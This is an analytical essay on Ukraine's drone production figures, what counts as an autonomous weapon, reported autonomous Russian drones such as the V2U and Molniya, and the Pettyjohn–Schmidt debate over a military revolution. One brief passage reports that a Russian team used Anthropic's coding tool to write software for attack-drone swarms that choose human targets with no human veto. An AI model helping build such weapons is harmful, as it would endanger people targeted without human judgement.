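# What Ukraine's mass drone production implies for forecasts of AI-enabled autonomous warfare

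## How many drones does Ukraine build, and what would count as autonomous warfare?

Drones, or uncrewed aircraft, have become the main weapon on the front line in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian companies built a few thousand that year, and in July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky put output at ten million a year. Analysts, officials and technology executives often cite this growth as evidence about how soon machines will fight without human direction. The strength of that evidence depends on what the production figures count and what "autonomous" means, and people use both the figures and the term loosely.

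Most of these aircraft are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small, cheap quadcopters that a pilot steers by live video, often through goggles and usually into the target. According to a November 2025 report on Ukraine's drone forces by the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), soldiers and volunteers made the first ones in 2022 by adapting commercial racing drones to carry munitions. Ukraine badly needed a substitute for artillery because it was firing 5,000 to 7,000 shells a day while Russia fired 40,000 to 60,000. By 2025, drones of all kinds engaged 80 to 85 per cent of front-line targets.

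A basic FPV drone costs about $400 to $500. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) reports a strike that the drone's maker announced and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces confirmed. Hitting a target usually takes several drones, because most hand-flown FPV drones fail to reach their target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts their success rate at around 10 to 20 per cent, which works out at five to ten drones, or $2,000 to $5,000, for each target. KSE reports a much lower estimate from the drone forces, an average of $850 to damage one target. That figure may include reusable bomber drones, which drop their munitions and return.

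Many of the failures come from jamming, which blocks the radio link between drone and pilot or the satellite signal the drone navigates by. An FPV drone sends video to the pilot and receives steering commands. A jammer drowns out these signals by broadcasting stronger noise on the same frequencies. The pilot's picture breaks up or the commands stop arriving, and the drone usually crashes or misses. Pilots respond by moving to other frequencies. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a paper for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, Oleksandra Molloy reports that drones have spread across such a wide range of new bands that jammers along the front cannot cover them all. Some makers avoid the problem with fibre-optic drones, which a pilot steers through a thin cable that the drone unreels in flight. Others install software that can finish the attack after the link fails, which raises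 the question of whether the drone counts as autonomous.

### The production figures

The series that analysts usually cite combines figures from several sources. Molloy gives figures for 2022 and 2025. For 2024, CSIS gives a total for all drones, while Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts FPV drones separately in *Rustem Umerov*, a statement named after the then minister. The 2026 figure is Zelensky's, reported by Struck-Feshchenko (2026) in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*. The plan for 2027 appears in Livingstone (2026), *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes*.

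| Year | Figure | Thing counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 5,000 | output of seven companies | Molloy |
| 2024 | nearly 2 million | output, all drones | CSIS |
| 2024 | over 1.5 million | output, FPV drones only | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
| 2025 | 4.5 million | output, FPV drones only | Molloy |
| 2026 | 10 million a year | output, all drones, as stated in July | Struck-Feshchenko |
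| 2027 | twice the 2026 level | planned supplies | Livingstone |

These rows don't form a single trend because they count different things. The 2025 row leaves out bombers, reconnaissance drones, interceptors and long-range strike drones, while the 2026 row includes them, so part of the apparent jump from 4.5 to 10 million is a change of category. The last row is a plan, and it concerns supplies to the forces, not production. Even Ukrainian reporting blurs this distinction. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Україна планує подвоїти випуск дронів у 2027 році* (2026) has a headline about doubling output, but in its text Defence Minister Yevhen Khmara tells EU ministers of a plan to double supplies.

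The 2022 figure is also uncertain. Interfax-Ukraine, relaying a report by the since-abolished Ministry of Strategic Industries, gives 1,200 drones for that year, about a quarter of Molloy's figure. The ministry counted only models that the state had formally approved for service, which would exclude much of what volunteers were building. The growth rate depends heavily on which figure is used, since output in 2025 was 900 times Molloy's 5,000 and 3,750 times the ministry's 1,200.

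Sources roughly agree on how many drones Ukraine built in 2024 but disagree on how many were FPV drones. Georgetown Security Studies Review reports 600,000 small drones in 2023 and 2.2 million in 2024. It classes more than two million of the 2024 drones as FPV, while the defence ministry counted a little over 1.5 million. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian Defense Ministry delivers over 1.2 million drones to defenders in 2024* gives a lower figure because it covers drones the ministry delivered to the forces. Outsiders have little means of settling such differences. In Ukrainian News' *Ukraine manages to exceed plans for production of drones*, the first deputy defence minister, Ivan Havryluk, confirmed that Ukraine had beaten its 2024 target of one million FPV drones but declined to give figures.

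"Produced" can also mean assembled from imported parts, which is what many Ukrainian factories do. The ministry's phrase for 2024 was "produced and assembled". In a survey cited by KSE, only 38 per cent of makers of drones, jammers and similar equipment got more than half their components from Ukrainian or Western suppliers. Much of the remaining supply of components comes from China.

Sources have given ten million drones a year as Ukraine's production goal, its capacity and its output, so they do not confirm one another. In May 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave it as Ukraine's goal for that year in the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, a public interview. In November 2025 KSE gave it as capacity, saying Ukraine "can produce up to 10 million drones annually". Capacity is what the factories could build if somebody paid for it. By Molloy's count, they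 built less than half that many FPV drones in 2025. By July 2026 ten million was being cited as annual output.

Official statements from mid-2026 are also hard to reconcile. Korshak (2026), in *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help Build Record 20 Million*, reported that in early June a deputy defence minister told NATO lawmakers that four million drones a year was nowhere near enough and that Ukraine could build 20 million if allies paid. Two weeks later Zelensky said Ukraine was to make about 10 million by the end of the year, according to bigmir)net's *Зеленський анонсував виготовлення 10 млн дронів* (2026). On 15 July he described 10 million as current output, saying "We make 10 million drones a year. 10, and there will be 20", according to BlackSeaNews' *Зеленський заявив, що Україна виробляє 10 млн дронів на рік*. He gave no date for the 20. A day later Novelly (2026), in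 *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how*, reported that a NATO deputy commander expected five million for the year.

These figures may differ partly because of confusion between the annual rate and the calendar-year total. Ten million a year is about 830,000 a month. If Ukraine reaches that pace in July, after averaging perhaps 375,000 a month the year before, it could finish the year well short of ten million. The figures of four and five million may also cover only FPV drones, or only drones with a buyer. These explanations are guesses. The sources support a range of roughly five to ten million for 2026, with the upper figure based on the president's word.

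*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reported in October 2026 that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency had reached almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025. That is an increase of almost 270 per cent, not 370, and it measures deliveries rather than production. The agency's contracts had grown even faster, to 5.5 times their earlier level, and the ministry credited foreign support as well as industry's larger capacity. An agency with more money can buy a larger share of what factories already make, so its deliveries can rise much faster than output.

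Molloy makes a much larger mistake in the opposite direction, describing the growth from 5,000 drones in 2022 to 4.5 million in 2025 as an increase of 900 per cent. That increase would give only 50,000 drones. The 2025 figure is 900 times the 2022 figure, an increase of 89,900 per cent. The two figures also measure different things, since the first covers the whole output of seven companies and the second covers only FPV drones.

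Reported drone use is lower than reported production. Molloy reports that Ukraine's armed forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. That is about 120,000 drones over 2024, when Ukraine built nearly 2 million, and more than 2.4 million over 2025, when it built at least 4.5 million. Several things could explain the 2025 gap. Some drones are stored or not flown until the following year, and others are wrecked in training or stripped for parts. The National Guard, which is formally separate from the armed forces, also flies FPV drones. The production figure may also be too high.

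The 2025 rate of use fits other evidence. According to KSE, Ukrainian pilots engage 30,000 to 45,000 targets a month with FPV drones. If those are hits, they would take between 150,000 and 450,000 drones at the success rate CSIS gives. No similar evidence supports the 2024 figure of 10,000 a month. An army short of shells is unlikely to have left more than nine in ten of its drones unused, so that figure probably describes the start of the year or some narrower category.

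The boom is nonetheless real, and it shows in the industry's finances as well as in the unit counts. OSW (2025), the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, found that Ukraine's drone makers lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in the first year of the invasion but made a profit of over 4.6 billion in 2023, on revenues above 44 billion. Output rose from thousands in 2022 to about two million in 2024 and to several million a year since. The sources don't support a more detailed trend than that, let alone an extrapolation.

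### From remote control to autonomous weapons

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". Ukraine has no legal definition, and CSIS found that Ukrainians often use "autonomous" for anything unmanned, or for a drone with a single automatic function. A drone described as autonomous in Ukraine may therefore not meet the US definition.

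The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone finds the target, decides to attack it and steers by remote control until impact. With terminal guidance, software flies the last stretch to a target that a human has already chosen. KSE describes a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that steers the drone after an operator marks a target from several hundred metres away. The operator can still step in, but if jamming cuts the link at that point, the attack continues and nobody can call it off. Even then, the drone is not an autonomous weapon system under the US definition, because a person chose that particular target.

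Automatic target recognition goes further by automating part of the search for targets. The software detects, classifies and tracks possible targets in sensor data, for instance by marking a vehicle in the video as a probable tank. Its place on the ladder depends on whether a person or the drone then chooses what to attack. If a pilot looks at the marked vehicle and orders the strike, the choice remains human. But if the drone goes on to attack whatever its software has classified as a tank, the machine has selected the target and the US definition applies. Both cases could use identical recognition software, so they are hard to tell apart from outside.

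A human in the loop must approve each attack, while a human on the loop supervises and can intervene without approving each one. The difference is large in practice because a supervisor who is distracted, or whose link to the weapon is down, will not stop an attack. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms. CSIS reports that people still make engagement decisions in Ukraine and calls this "human in the loop", but it also uses the phrase for an operator's power to override an autonomous weapon, which is closer to being on the loop.

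A swarm is many drones that coordinate their behaviour among themselves, so using many drones at once does not necessarily make a swarm. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS notes that people operated the machines manually from a distance. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the term "stack" for several drones that work together while their human operators coordinate them. Even a true swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon system, because its drones could divide up an area and search it together while a person approved every strike.

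The ladder is a simplification, and its rungs have no fixed order. The Fourth Law's version has five levels: terminal guidance, automatic bombing, autonomous target selection, autonomous navigation and full autonomy. It places navigation above target selection, but a drone can navigate autonomously without selecting its own target. KSE describes fixed-wing bombers that fly pre-programmed missions by satellite navigation, with no pilot at the controls, to strike stationary targets. Such a bomber is more independent than any FPV drone for most of its route, but its crew still chooses the target before take-off.

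A production total counts each of these machines as one drone, whether a pilot or software chooses its target. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, a figure that could not be worked out from the production total.

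## How much of the drone fighting is autonomous?

People still do most of the work in a Ukrainian drone strike, and software has mainly taken over the last stretch of the flight. The most detailed baseline is Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS study, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", chiefly because the technology was not good enough. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published in June 2025 by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, took a similar view.

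Bondar defined autonomy strictly, as the ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A fairly crude machine that chose its own targets could fall well short of this standard and still be an autonomous weapon system under the US definition.

### One strike from search to impact

Often one drone finds a target and another hits it. In one of CSIS's examples, a German-made reconnaissance drone called Vector locates a target and sends the position to a heavier strike drone. Algorithms in VEZHA, the defence ministry's video system, help people search drone footage by placing feeds that show fighting or troop movements ahead of feeds of empty fields. They also pick out objects too small or blurred for a tired analyst to notice. But human operators still did most of the classifying and logging when Bondar wrote.

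A person then decides whether to attack, and a pilot flies the FPV drone towards the target. As the drone gets closer, automatic target recognition may mark objects in the picture. According to CSIS, the range at which drones could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat and 2 km in the best conditions. Fog, darkness and dense streets make the software less reliable. The study is inconsistent about decoys. According to its summary, AI counters decoys that fool the human eye, but a later chapter lists inflatable tanks among the things that confuse the algorithms.

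Once a pilot has locked a drone onto a target, software can steer it the rest of the way. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv of a drone from The Fourth Law, whose software takes over for the last 500 metres. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving and let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, then flew itself to the car.

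The reporter therefore saw a drone follow a moving vehicle that a person had chosen. A lone car on a dirt road, with no enemy nearby, is an easier target than a camouflaged gun. Other parts of the account, including the claims that such drones are hard to jam and that safeguards stop them from going rogue, come from the company. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that a large lead in capability can make a force "10,000 times more effective", which is far beyond anything in the CSIS figures.

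Some companies want to automate the choice of target as well. ZIR System, another Ukrainian firm in the CSIS study, makes software that recognises objects such as soldiers, tanks, artillery and civilian cars. The company says the software locks on from 1 km away and can work without a pilot at up to 3 km. ZIR is also developing a system that would fly to a given zone, find targets there and attack them without any communication. Such a weapon would meet the US definition. It would also need better recognition than today's drones, because no pilot would check each lock and catch the software's mistakes.

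### How much guidance improves a drone

The case for guidance rests on CSIS's estimate that drones succeed around 70 to 80 per cent of the time with autonomous navigation, and 10 to 20 per cent without it. Autonomous navigation here includes the last stretch to the target, where jamming most often defeats a pilot. CSIS describes the gain as "three to four times", but the midpoints of its ranges, 15 and 75 per cent, give a factor of five.

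If every drone has the same chance *p* of success and each attempt is independent, a hit takes 1/*p* drones on average, or 6.7 drones at 15 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. CSIS reports that one or two drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine. Eight or nine fits the lower part of CSIS's range for unguided drones.

A thousand drones would therefore score about 150 hits without guidance and 750 with it. Adding guidance to the whole fleet would increase hits as much as a fivefold rise in production, which is roughly how much Ukraine's reported output grew between 2024 and 2026 if Zelensky's figure of ten million is right. To get the same result from extra unguided drones, pilots would have to fly five times as many missions. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Based on hits alone, a guided drone would be worth buying at up to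 five times the price of an unguided one, or about $2,000 to $2,500.

These success rates come from a study based on interviews with manufacturers, who sell the technology, and officers, who want more of it, not from a controlled trial. A fair test would randomly assign guided and unguided drones to similar targets on the same days. Without one, part of the difference could come from how units use the drones, for example if they save the guided ones for clear weather or exposed vehicles. The rates also depend on what counts as success. CSIS notes that precision is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a reasonable radius, not on a specific point. That may be enough against a group of soldiers but not against a tank.

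The formula also assumes that all targets are equally hard to hit. Suppose that half of them are under heavy jamming, where 5 per cent of drones succeed, and half are in the open, where 25 per cent do. The average success rate is still 15 per cent, but a jammed target takes an average of 20 drones and an open one takes 4, so the average across both is 12, not the 6.7 that the formula gives. Software that works through jamming would save the most drones on the hardest targets. An overall success rate doesn't show that benefit, or any weakness against decoys or in fog.

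### How much of the fleet has guidance

In 2024 very little of it did. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying that year equalled 0.5 per cent of its output. The comparison is rough, because it sets purchases against production and because "AI-enhanced" covers several functions. With the midpoint success rates, the effect of a larger share looks like this:

| Share of drones with guidance | Hits from 1,000 drones |
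|---|---|
| None | 150 |
| 0.5 per cent | 153 |
| 50 per cent | 450 |
| All | 750 |

At the 2024 share, then, guidance would have raised hits by only 2 per cent. The share has probably grown a good deal since. According to NPR, dozens of Ukrainian units now use The Fourth Law's drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes the automatic final lock as the only use of machine vision to have reached a large scale by August 2026. Neither source gives a percentage.

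The share of drones with guidance matters more than the dispute over whether Ukraine is building five million or ten million drones this year. At the success rates above, five million drones, half of them with guidance, would score one and a half times as many hits as ten million without it. Even a high share would not show how many drones choose their own targets, since pilots could be locking every drone in the count onto its target by hand.

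### Russian drones without a pilot

The clearest reports of drones that choose their own targets concern Russian drones, and most of the evidence comes from Ukrainians who have examined the wreckage. A drone may be called "autonomous" because it navigates without satellites, for instance by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures of the terrain, or because it chooses a target without a human. Investigators can establish fairly easily from wreckage that nobody was steering, but it is much harder to establish that software picked the target, because a drone flying to a fixed point that a person chose before launch doesn't need a pilot either.

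In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) judged that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but none of the communication equipment an operator would need to control the drones. Bondar adds that V2Us have flown under jamming, selected targets independently and moved in coordinated groups.

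The missing radio equipment is good physical evidence that no pilot was in control. The computer shows only that the drone could have run such software. The claim that the drones chose their own targets is inferred from their behaviour, and it would be most convincing where a V2U turned to attack a vehicle that had not been there at launch. Bondar used Russian policy documents, media reports and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and checked them in interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts. She uses the word "likely" in her summary but treats the arrival of fully autonomous weapons as a fact in her introduction. The evidence she summarises supports the more cautious wording.

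Her two reports, about a year apart, disagree less than they seem to, because they use different standards for autonomy. In the first, which was mainly about Ukraine's systems, she required competence in complex and unpredictable surroundings. In the second, on Russia, she describes something narrower, "not comprehensive autonomy but functional independence at the tactical edge". A V2U that attacks whatever its software recognises could meet the second standard without meeting the first.

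#### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a small fixed-wing Russian drone, killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) was among the reports that attributed the deaths to an autonomous weapon. Three days before the attack, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) had reported AI-controlled Molniyas over the city.

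According to Meduza, Ukrainian investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. Its onboard computer was unencrypted, so experts were able to find terrain images that the drone could use to stay on course. They said the code showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

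The terrain images are evidence that the drone could navigate without satellites, and the code is evidence that it could select targets. Target selection is harder for outsiders to verify. New York Times reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper's article did not show the one that killed the three civilians. Readers have to rely on Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with the drone's maker, for what the code contained. Their account is specific, though, and Ukrainians had found a similar drone before the attack, with a camera and a computer but no antenna.

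Even if the officials are right, a person made part of the choice. They believe that an operator sends the drone to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the software then picks something there to hit, such as a propane tank. So the operator selected the target only if the station, rather than the tank, counts as the target. Operators decide less as the area they specify grows, and very little if they name only a city district.

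The drone may also have missed the target its software selected. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it crashed into a wall while trying to reach the petrol station, and that the debris killed the three. By this account, an autonomous drone caused the deaths of people its software had not selected.

Ukraine is running similar trials. Meduza cites Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, as saying that Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Two months after the Zaporizhzhia attack, Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that both sides had deployed semi-autonomous drones but that fully autonomous ones did not yet dominate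 the battlefield.

#### The December strikes on Kyiv

Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that, according to an investigation by the Ukrainian technology site AIN and the intelligence firm Molfar, used an autonomous guidance system. As Kryzhanivska (2026) summarises their findings in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia began work on the technology in 2023 and now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites. Some designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. Kryzhanivska does not say that the drones used against Kyiv were among them, so "autonomous guidance" may mean only that they navigated to the city on their own.

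Ukrainian officials say Russia increasingly attacks Kyiv with drones that detect targets with AI to get around jamming, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser on military technology, said that a jammed drone keeps looking for a target until its fuel runs out under its standard program, and strikes anywhere under another setting.

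If Beskrestnov is right, software can take over the choice of target when a drone is jammed mid-flight. The same model of drone could then hit a target chosen by a person one day and act as an autonomous weapon the next, depending on whether it was jammed. A drone that strikes anywhere is not selecting a target in any useful sense, but it is just as dangerous to the people below.

Either software that had lost its intended target or a deliberate campaign could explain where the drones landed. On 2 December one damaged a car park beside the National Opera, and the German embassy opposite. The next day another hit the roof of a shopping centre and killed at least four people. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's presidential office, accused Russia of openly targeting diplomatic missions. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, saw a change in Russian tactics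 and a greater willingness to take risks. Both men's explanations attribute the strikes to decisions by Russian commanders.

The timing of the raids is ambiguous too. Kryzhanivska cites Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. He argues that Russia is using the city to test camera-based guidance. Daylight helps cameras, but it also helps an attacker who wants to disrupt ordinary life, which Zelensky described as the purpose of the raids.

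These accounts rely partly on the same few specialists, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Beskrestnov, whose explanation is central to the claims about Kyiv, is also a source for TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*, about a recovered Molniya with no visible control antenna.

### Robots in groups

Using many machines in one attack is further along than getting them to coordinate themselves. In the December 2024 attack near Lyptsi, ground vehicles with machine guns and munitions cleared mines and fired on Russian positions while FPV drones supported them from the air. CSIS reports that the attack destroyed the positions. The surviving machines returned to Ukrainian lines. Soldiers stayed out of the assault, but people operated the robots remotely and still made the decisions. Ukrainian companies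 had barely begun to explore autonomous navigation for ground vehicles.

CSIS described Ukrainian swarming in 2025 as limited to small-scale experiments. Nobody had yet built a full swarm. Swarming is difficult partly because drones that coordinate by radio give the enemy another link to jam.

Russia's V2U may avoid that problem. Bondar reports that the drones use visual markings for "swarm-like coordination", which would let them keep together by camera. A real swarm would also have to divide up targets and adjust when it lost members. The six silent Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia are even weaker evidence of swarming, because drones launched at the same time on the same route will arrive as a group without coordinating.

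Some developers are trying to combine swarming with target selection. The trade site DroneXL reports that Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, found that a freelance Russian team had used its programming tool to write software for swarms of attack drones. The drones would pick their own targets, including people, with no human veto. The finding is evidence that programmers are working on such swarms, but fighting this way would still require drones that can carry the software into combat and recognise targets reliably there.

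## What did analysts forecast, and how have their forecasts held up?

Among analysts of Ukraine's drones, Pettyjohn and Schmidt disagree most sharply. Pettyjohn argued in early 2024 that drones had not revolutionised war, while Schmidt said in 2026 that they had brought about the largest revolution in military affairs in history. A revolution in military affairs is a change in technology, doctrine and organisation that fundamentally alters how wars are fought. Pettyjohn underestimated how much of the killing would soon be done by cheap drones. Schmidt saw this earlier, but he has been predicting drone swarms since 2023, and they have yet to become a normal way of fighting.

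### Pettyjohn's case against a revolution

In CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), Pettyjohn gave three main reasons for her verdict: humans still piloted most drones, the drones were not broadly networked, and their small size kept their effects local. She also noted that much of the technology was commercial, that each side could quickly copy the other, and that neither had gained a decisive edge.

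She ranked drones well below artillery and thought their most important job was to find targets for the guns. A month later, in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (Pettyjohn, 2024), she described how a stack of drones does this. One high-flying drone spots a possible target, a cheaper one checks that it is worth attacking, and a third sends its exact position to the howitzers. She argued that FPV drones could not replace howitzers because a standard American 155 mm shell holds almost 24 pounds of explosive and an FPV drone carries about three. Large salvos of FPV drones were also difficult because each drone needed its own skilled pilot and radio interference limited how many could fly at once.

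She drew on secondary sources, social media videos, and confidential interviews with American and NATO officials and outside experts. She did no fieldwork in Ukraine. Because nearly all the videos showed successful strikes, she used them to establish which drones each side had, not how well the drones worked.

The study's timing matters more than these limits. Its survey of the war ends in late summer 2023, and Pettyjohn herself says FPV drones proliferated in the six months or so after that. Ukraine then built nearly two million drones in 2024. Her verdict therefore describes the war before mass production, and people who cite it in arguments about today's numbers are applying it to conditions the study could not have tested.

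Pettyjohn also wrote that drones might "truly revolutionize warfare" as they became more autonomous and better connected with other weapons, but she doubted that this was close. In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (Freedberg, 2024), she said she was "on the skeptical side" about the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that could supposedly find and attack targets by itself. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian drones at the research organisation CNA, thought her assessment was accurate but expected both armies to scale up the technology once they got it right.

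Other sceptics went further. CNAS cites Stephen Biddle's 2023 article on why new technology had not revolutionised the war, and a 2022 article by Antonio Calcara and co-authors on the "hider-finder competition" in air warfare. The sceptics argued that drones do the same jobs as older weapons without a person on board, that jammers and air defences can stop them, and that troops can survive them by spreading out and hiding. Pettyjohn took a middle position, accepting that drones had transformed the battlefield.

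Her view had changed only slightly by early 2025, when The Cipher Brief interviewed her for its *Expert Q&A*. She said small drones had "profoundly transformed close combat", but only out to 10 or 20 km, and were still "more of a complement than a replacement" for other weapons. She still saw no prospect of a huge swarm, because the drones' cheap radios would interfere with one another. Better radios would solve that problem but cost more. The interview took place before the highest estimates of drones' share of casualties appeared, so she could not address them.

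### Schmidt's case for one

CNAS cites Schmidt's July 2023 Wall Street Journal article, "The Future of War Has Come in Ukraine: Drone Swarms", for the opposing view. Seven months later, Pettyjohn found stacks of drones but no true swarms.

Schmidt's next major statement described more of the change as still to come. In *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (Milley and Schmidt, 2024), he and Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that "increasingly autonomous weapons systems and powerful algorithms" would dominate future wars. They said ground robots would probably lead the first phase of any war, doing everything from reconnaissance to direct attacks. But they conceded that no country had yet created the software to fully power automated weapons, or begun to produce the hardware at the scale it needed.

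By August 2025 Schmidt was making a stronger claim about the present, arguing in *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (Schmidt 2025), written with Greg Grant of CNAS, that drones had "largely supplanted" older weapons, including tanks, mortars and even artillery and aircraft. A Ukrainian brigade's strength, once judged mostly by its Western tanks and guns, now depended on how many skilled drone operators it had and whether it could use drones at scale. This argument concerns cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers, and it would hold even if a human flew every drone.

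At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to The Sociable, Schmidt spoke of inexpensive systems that work well in swarms and said, "That technology now works." That month he also wrote a column for the Financial Times, which Charter 97's *Ex-Google Head Voices Future Forecasts After Visit To Ukraine* (2026) summarises. In it he described remotely controlled and increasingly automated swarms as the next phase of the war, for which he said Ukraine was ready, although according to a 2023 headline swarms had already "come".

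The column also contains good evidence for Pettyjohn's claim that drones alone would not decide the war. Russia took less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025, and Schmidt put the odds of a drone killing an attacking Russian soldier at about one in three. Ukrainian officials estimated that 30,000 to 35,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded each month. Yet Russia kept attacking, and Schmidt saw no clear point at which it would give up.

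He made his boldest claim a few months later in Noema's *AI & Drones*, where he spoke of "the largest revolution in military affairs in history". He argued for studying the whole system that lets an army see, decide, communicate and strike faster than its enemy, rather than the individual drone. He also described an era of "precision mass", in which cheap drones and sensors mean that armies no longer have to choose between firing a lot inaccurately and firing a few expensive guided weapons. Other writers call the same idea "precise mass". The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Autonomous Ukraine* also describes cheap drones that can disable multimillion-dollar equipment as a new precedent, and forecasts "a starring role" for autonomous weapons in future conflicts.

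#### What each side stands to gain

Schmidt has a financial stake in the outcome. The 2024 essay disclosed that he was a longtime investor in defence technology, and the 2025 article added that he was investing in companies that supply drones to Ukraine. Noema names two of his ventures, White Stork and Swift Beat. According to The Insider's *General AI*, Swift Beat is now called Perennial Autonomy and is one of the main companies bringing AI to the Ukrainian front.

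He could still be right despite these interests, and his regular visits since September 2022 gave him a closer view than Pettyjohn had for her study. But he sells in the market he is describing when he says that swarming technology works, so that claim needs more outside support than his remarks about how brigades measure their strength, which a competitor could make just as easily.

The Smith Richardson Foundation, a charity, funded Pettyjohn's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), and Pettyjohn thanks it in the acknowledgements. CNAS, which published the study, says that it keeps sole editorial control over its work and names all its donors every year. CNAS also published the opening of Schmidt's 2025 article on its website, so the two positions do not belong to rival institutions.

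#### What would count as a revolution

Analysts disagree partly over what counts as a revolution. Pettyjohn uses the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich's definition, which requires a fundamental change in "the character and conduct of a conflict" and a dramatic rise in military effectiveness, often tenfold or more. She adds that revolutions make old weapons and ways of fighting obsolete, and that armies must reorganise around the new ones.

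Drones have clearly changed how the war is fought near the front. Russian attackers now advance mostly in small groups on foot or on motorcycles, because a drone can hit almost anything that moves. Ukraine has also created a separate drone service. In 2024 Pettyjohn said that Zelensky's plan for this service "could be the harbinger of a revolution".

There is less evidence of a tenfold rise in effectiveness. CSIS's success rates imply that drones with guidance hit their targets five times as often as drones without it. Nobody has published a comparable figure for whole armies, and the slow movement of the front doesn't suggest a tenfold rise.

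Pettyjohn's point that both sides copy each other matters less here because the definition she quotes does not require one side to gain a lasting advantage. A weapon that both armies have can change how they fight while leaving them deadlocked. Schmidt compares the future front line to the no-man's land of the First World War. On balance, the fighting within about 20 km of the front now seems to meet most of Krepinevich's test for a revolution, but the case for calling the whole war a revolution is weaker.

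### Drones against artillery

Pettyjohn's claim that small drones could not match artillery is the easiest of her judgements to test, but whether it has held up depends on the measure. Schmidt reported in August 2025 that Ukrainian drone strikes accounted for 80 per cent of Russian casualties and 90 per cent of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles. In Noema, he put the share of casualties at 96 per cent for March 2026. The New Republic's *The Horrifying, AI-Enhanced Future of War Is Here* attributes 70 to 80 per cent of casualties on both sides to drones, nearly four years into the war.

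Schmidt names no source for the 96 per cent figure. It covers a single month, so it presumably comes from Ukrainian military records, since nobody else could count Russian casualties by weapon so quickly. Those records probably overstate the share of casualties caused by drones, because an FPV drone films its attack almost until impact, while a shell may wound people whom no camera sees. The problem Pettyjohn identified with strike videos in 2024 could therefore affect casualty counts as well.

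The jump from 80 to 96 per cent also deserves some suspicion. If Russia was losing 30,000 to 35,000 soldiers a month throughout, monthly casualties from all other weapons would have fallen from 6,000–7,000 to 1,200–1,400. That could happen if drones now stop most attackers before they come within range of other weapons. But the two percentages may measure different things, because the first refers to drone strikes and the second to casualties caused by drone units. A drone unit might take credit for soldiers it found but artillery killed.

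Measured by share of casualties, Pettyjohn's claim no longer holds. Even the lowest of these estimates, 70 per cent, means drones cause more than twice as many casualties as all other weapons combined.

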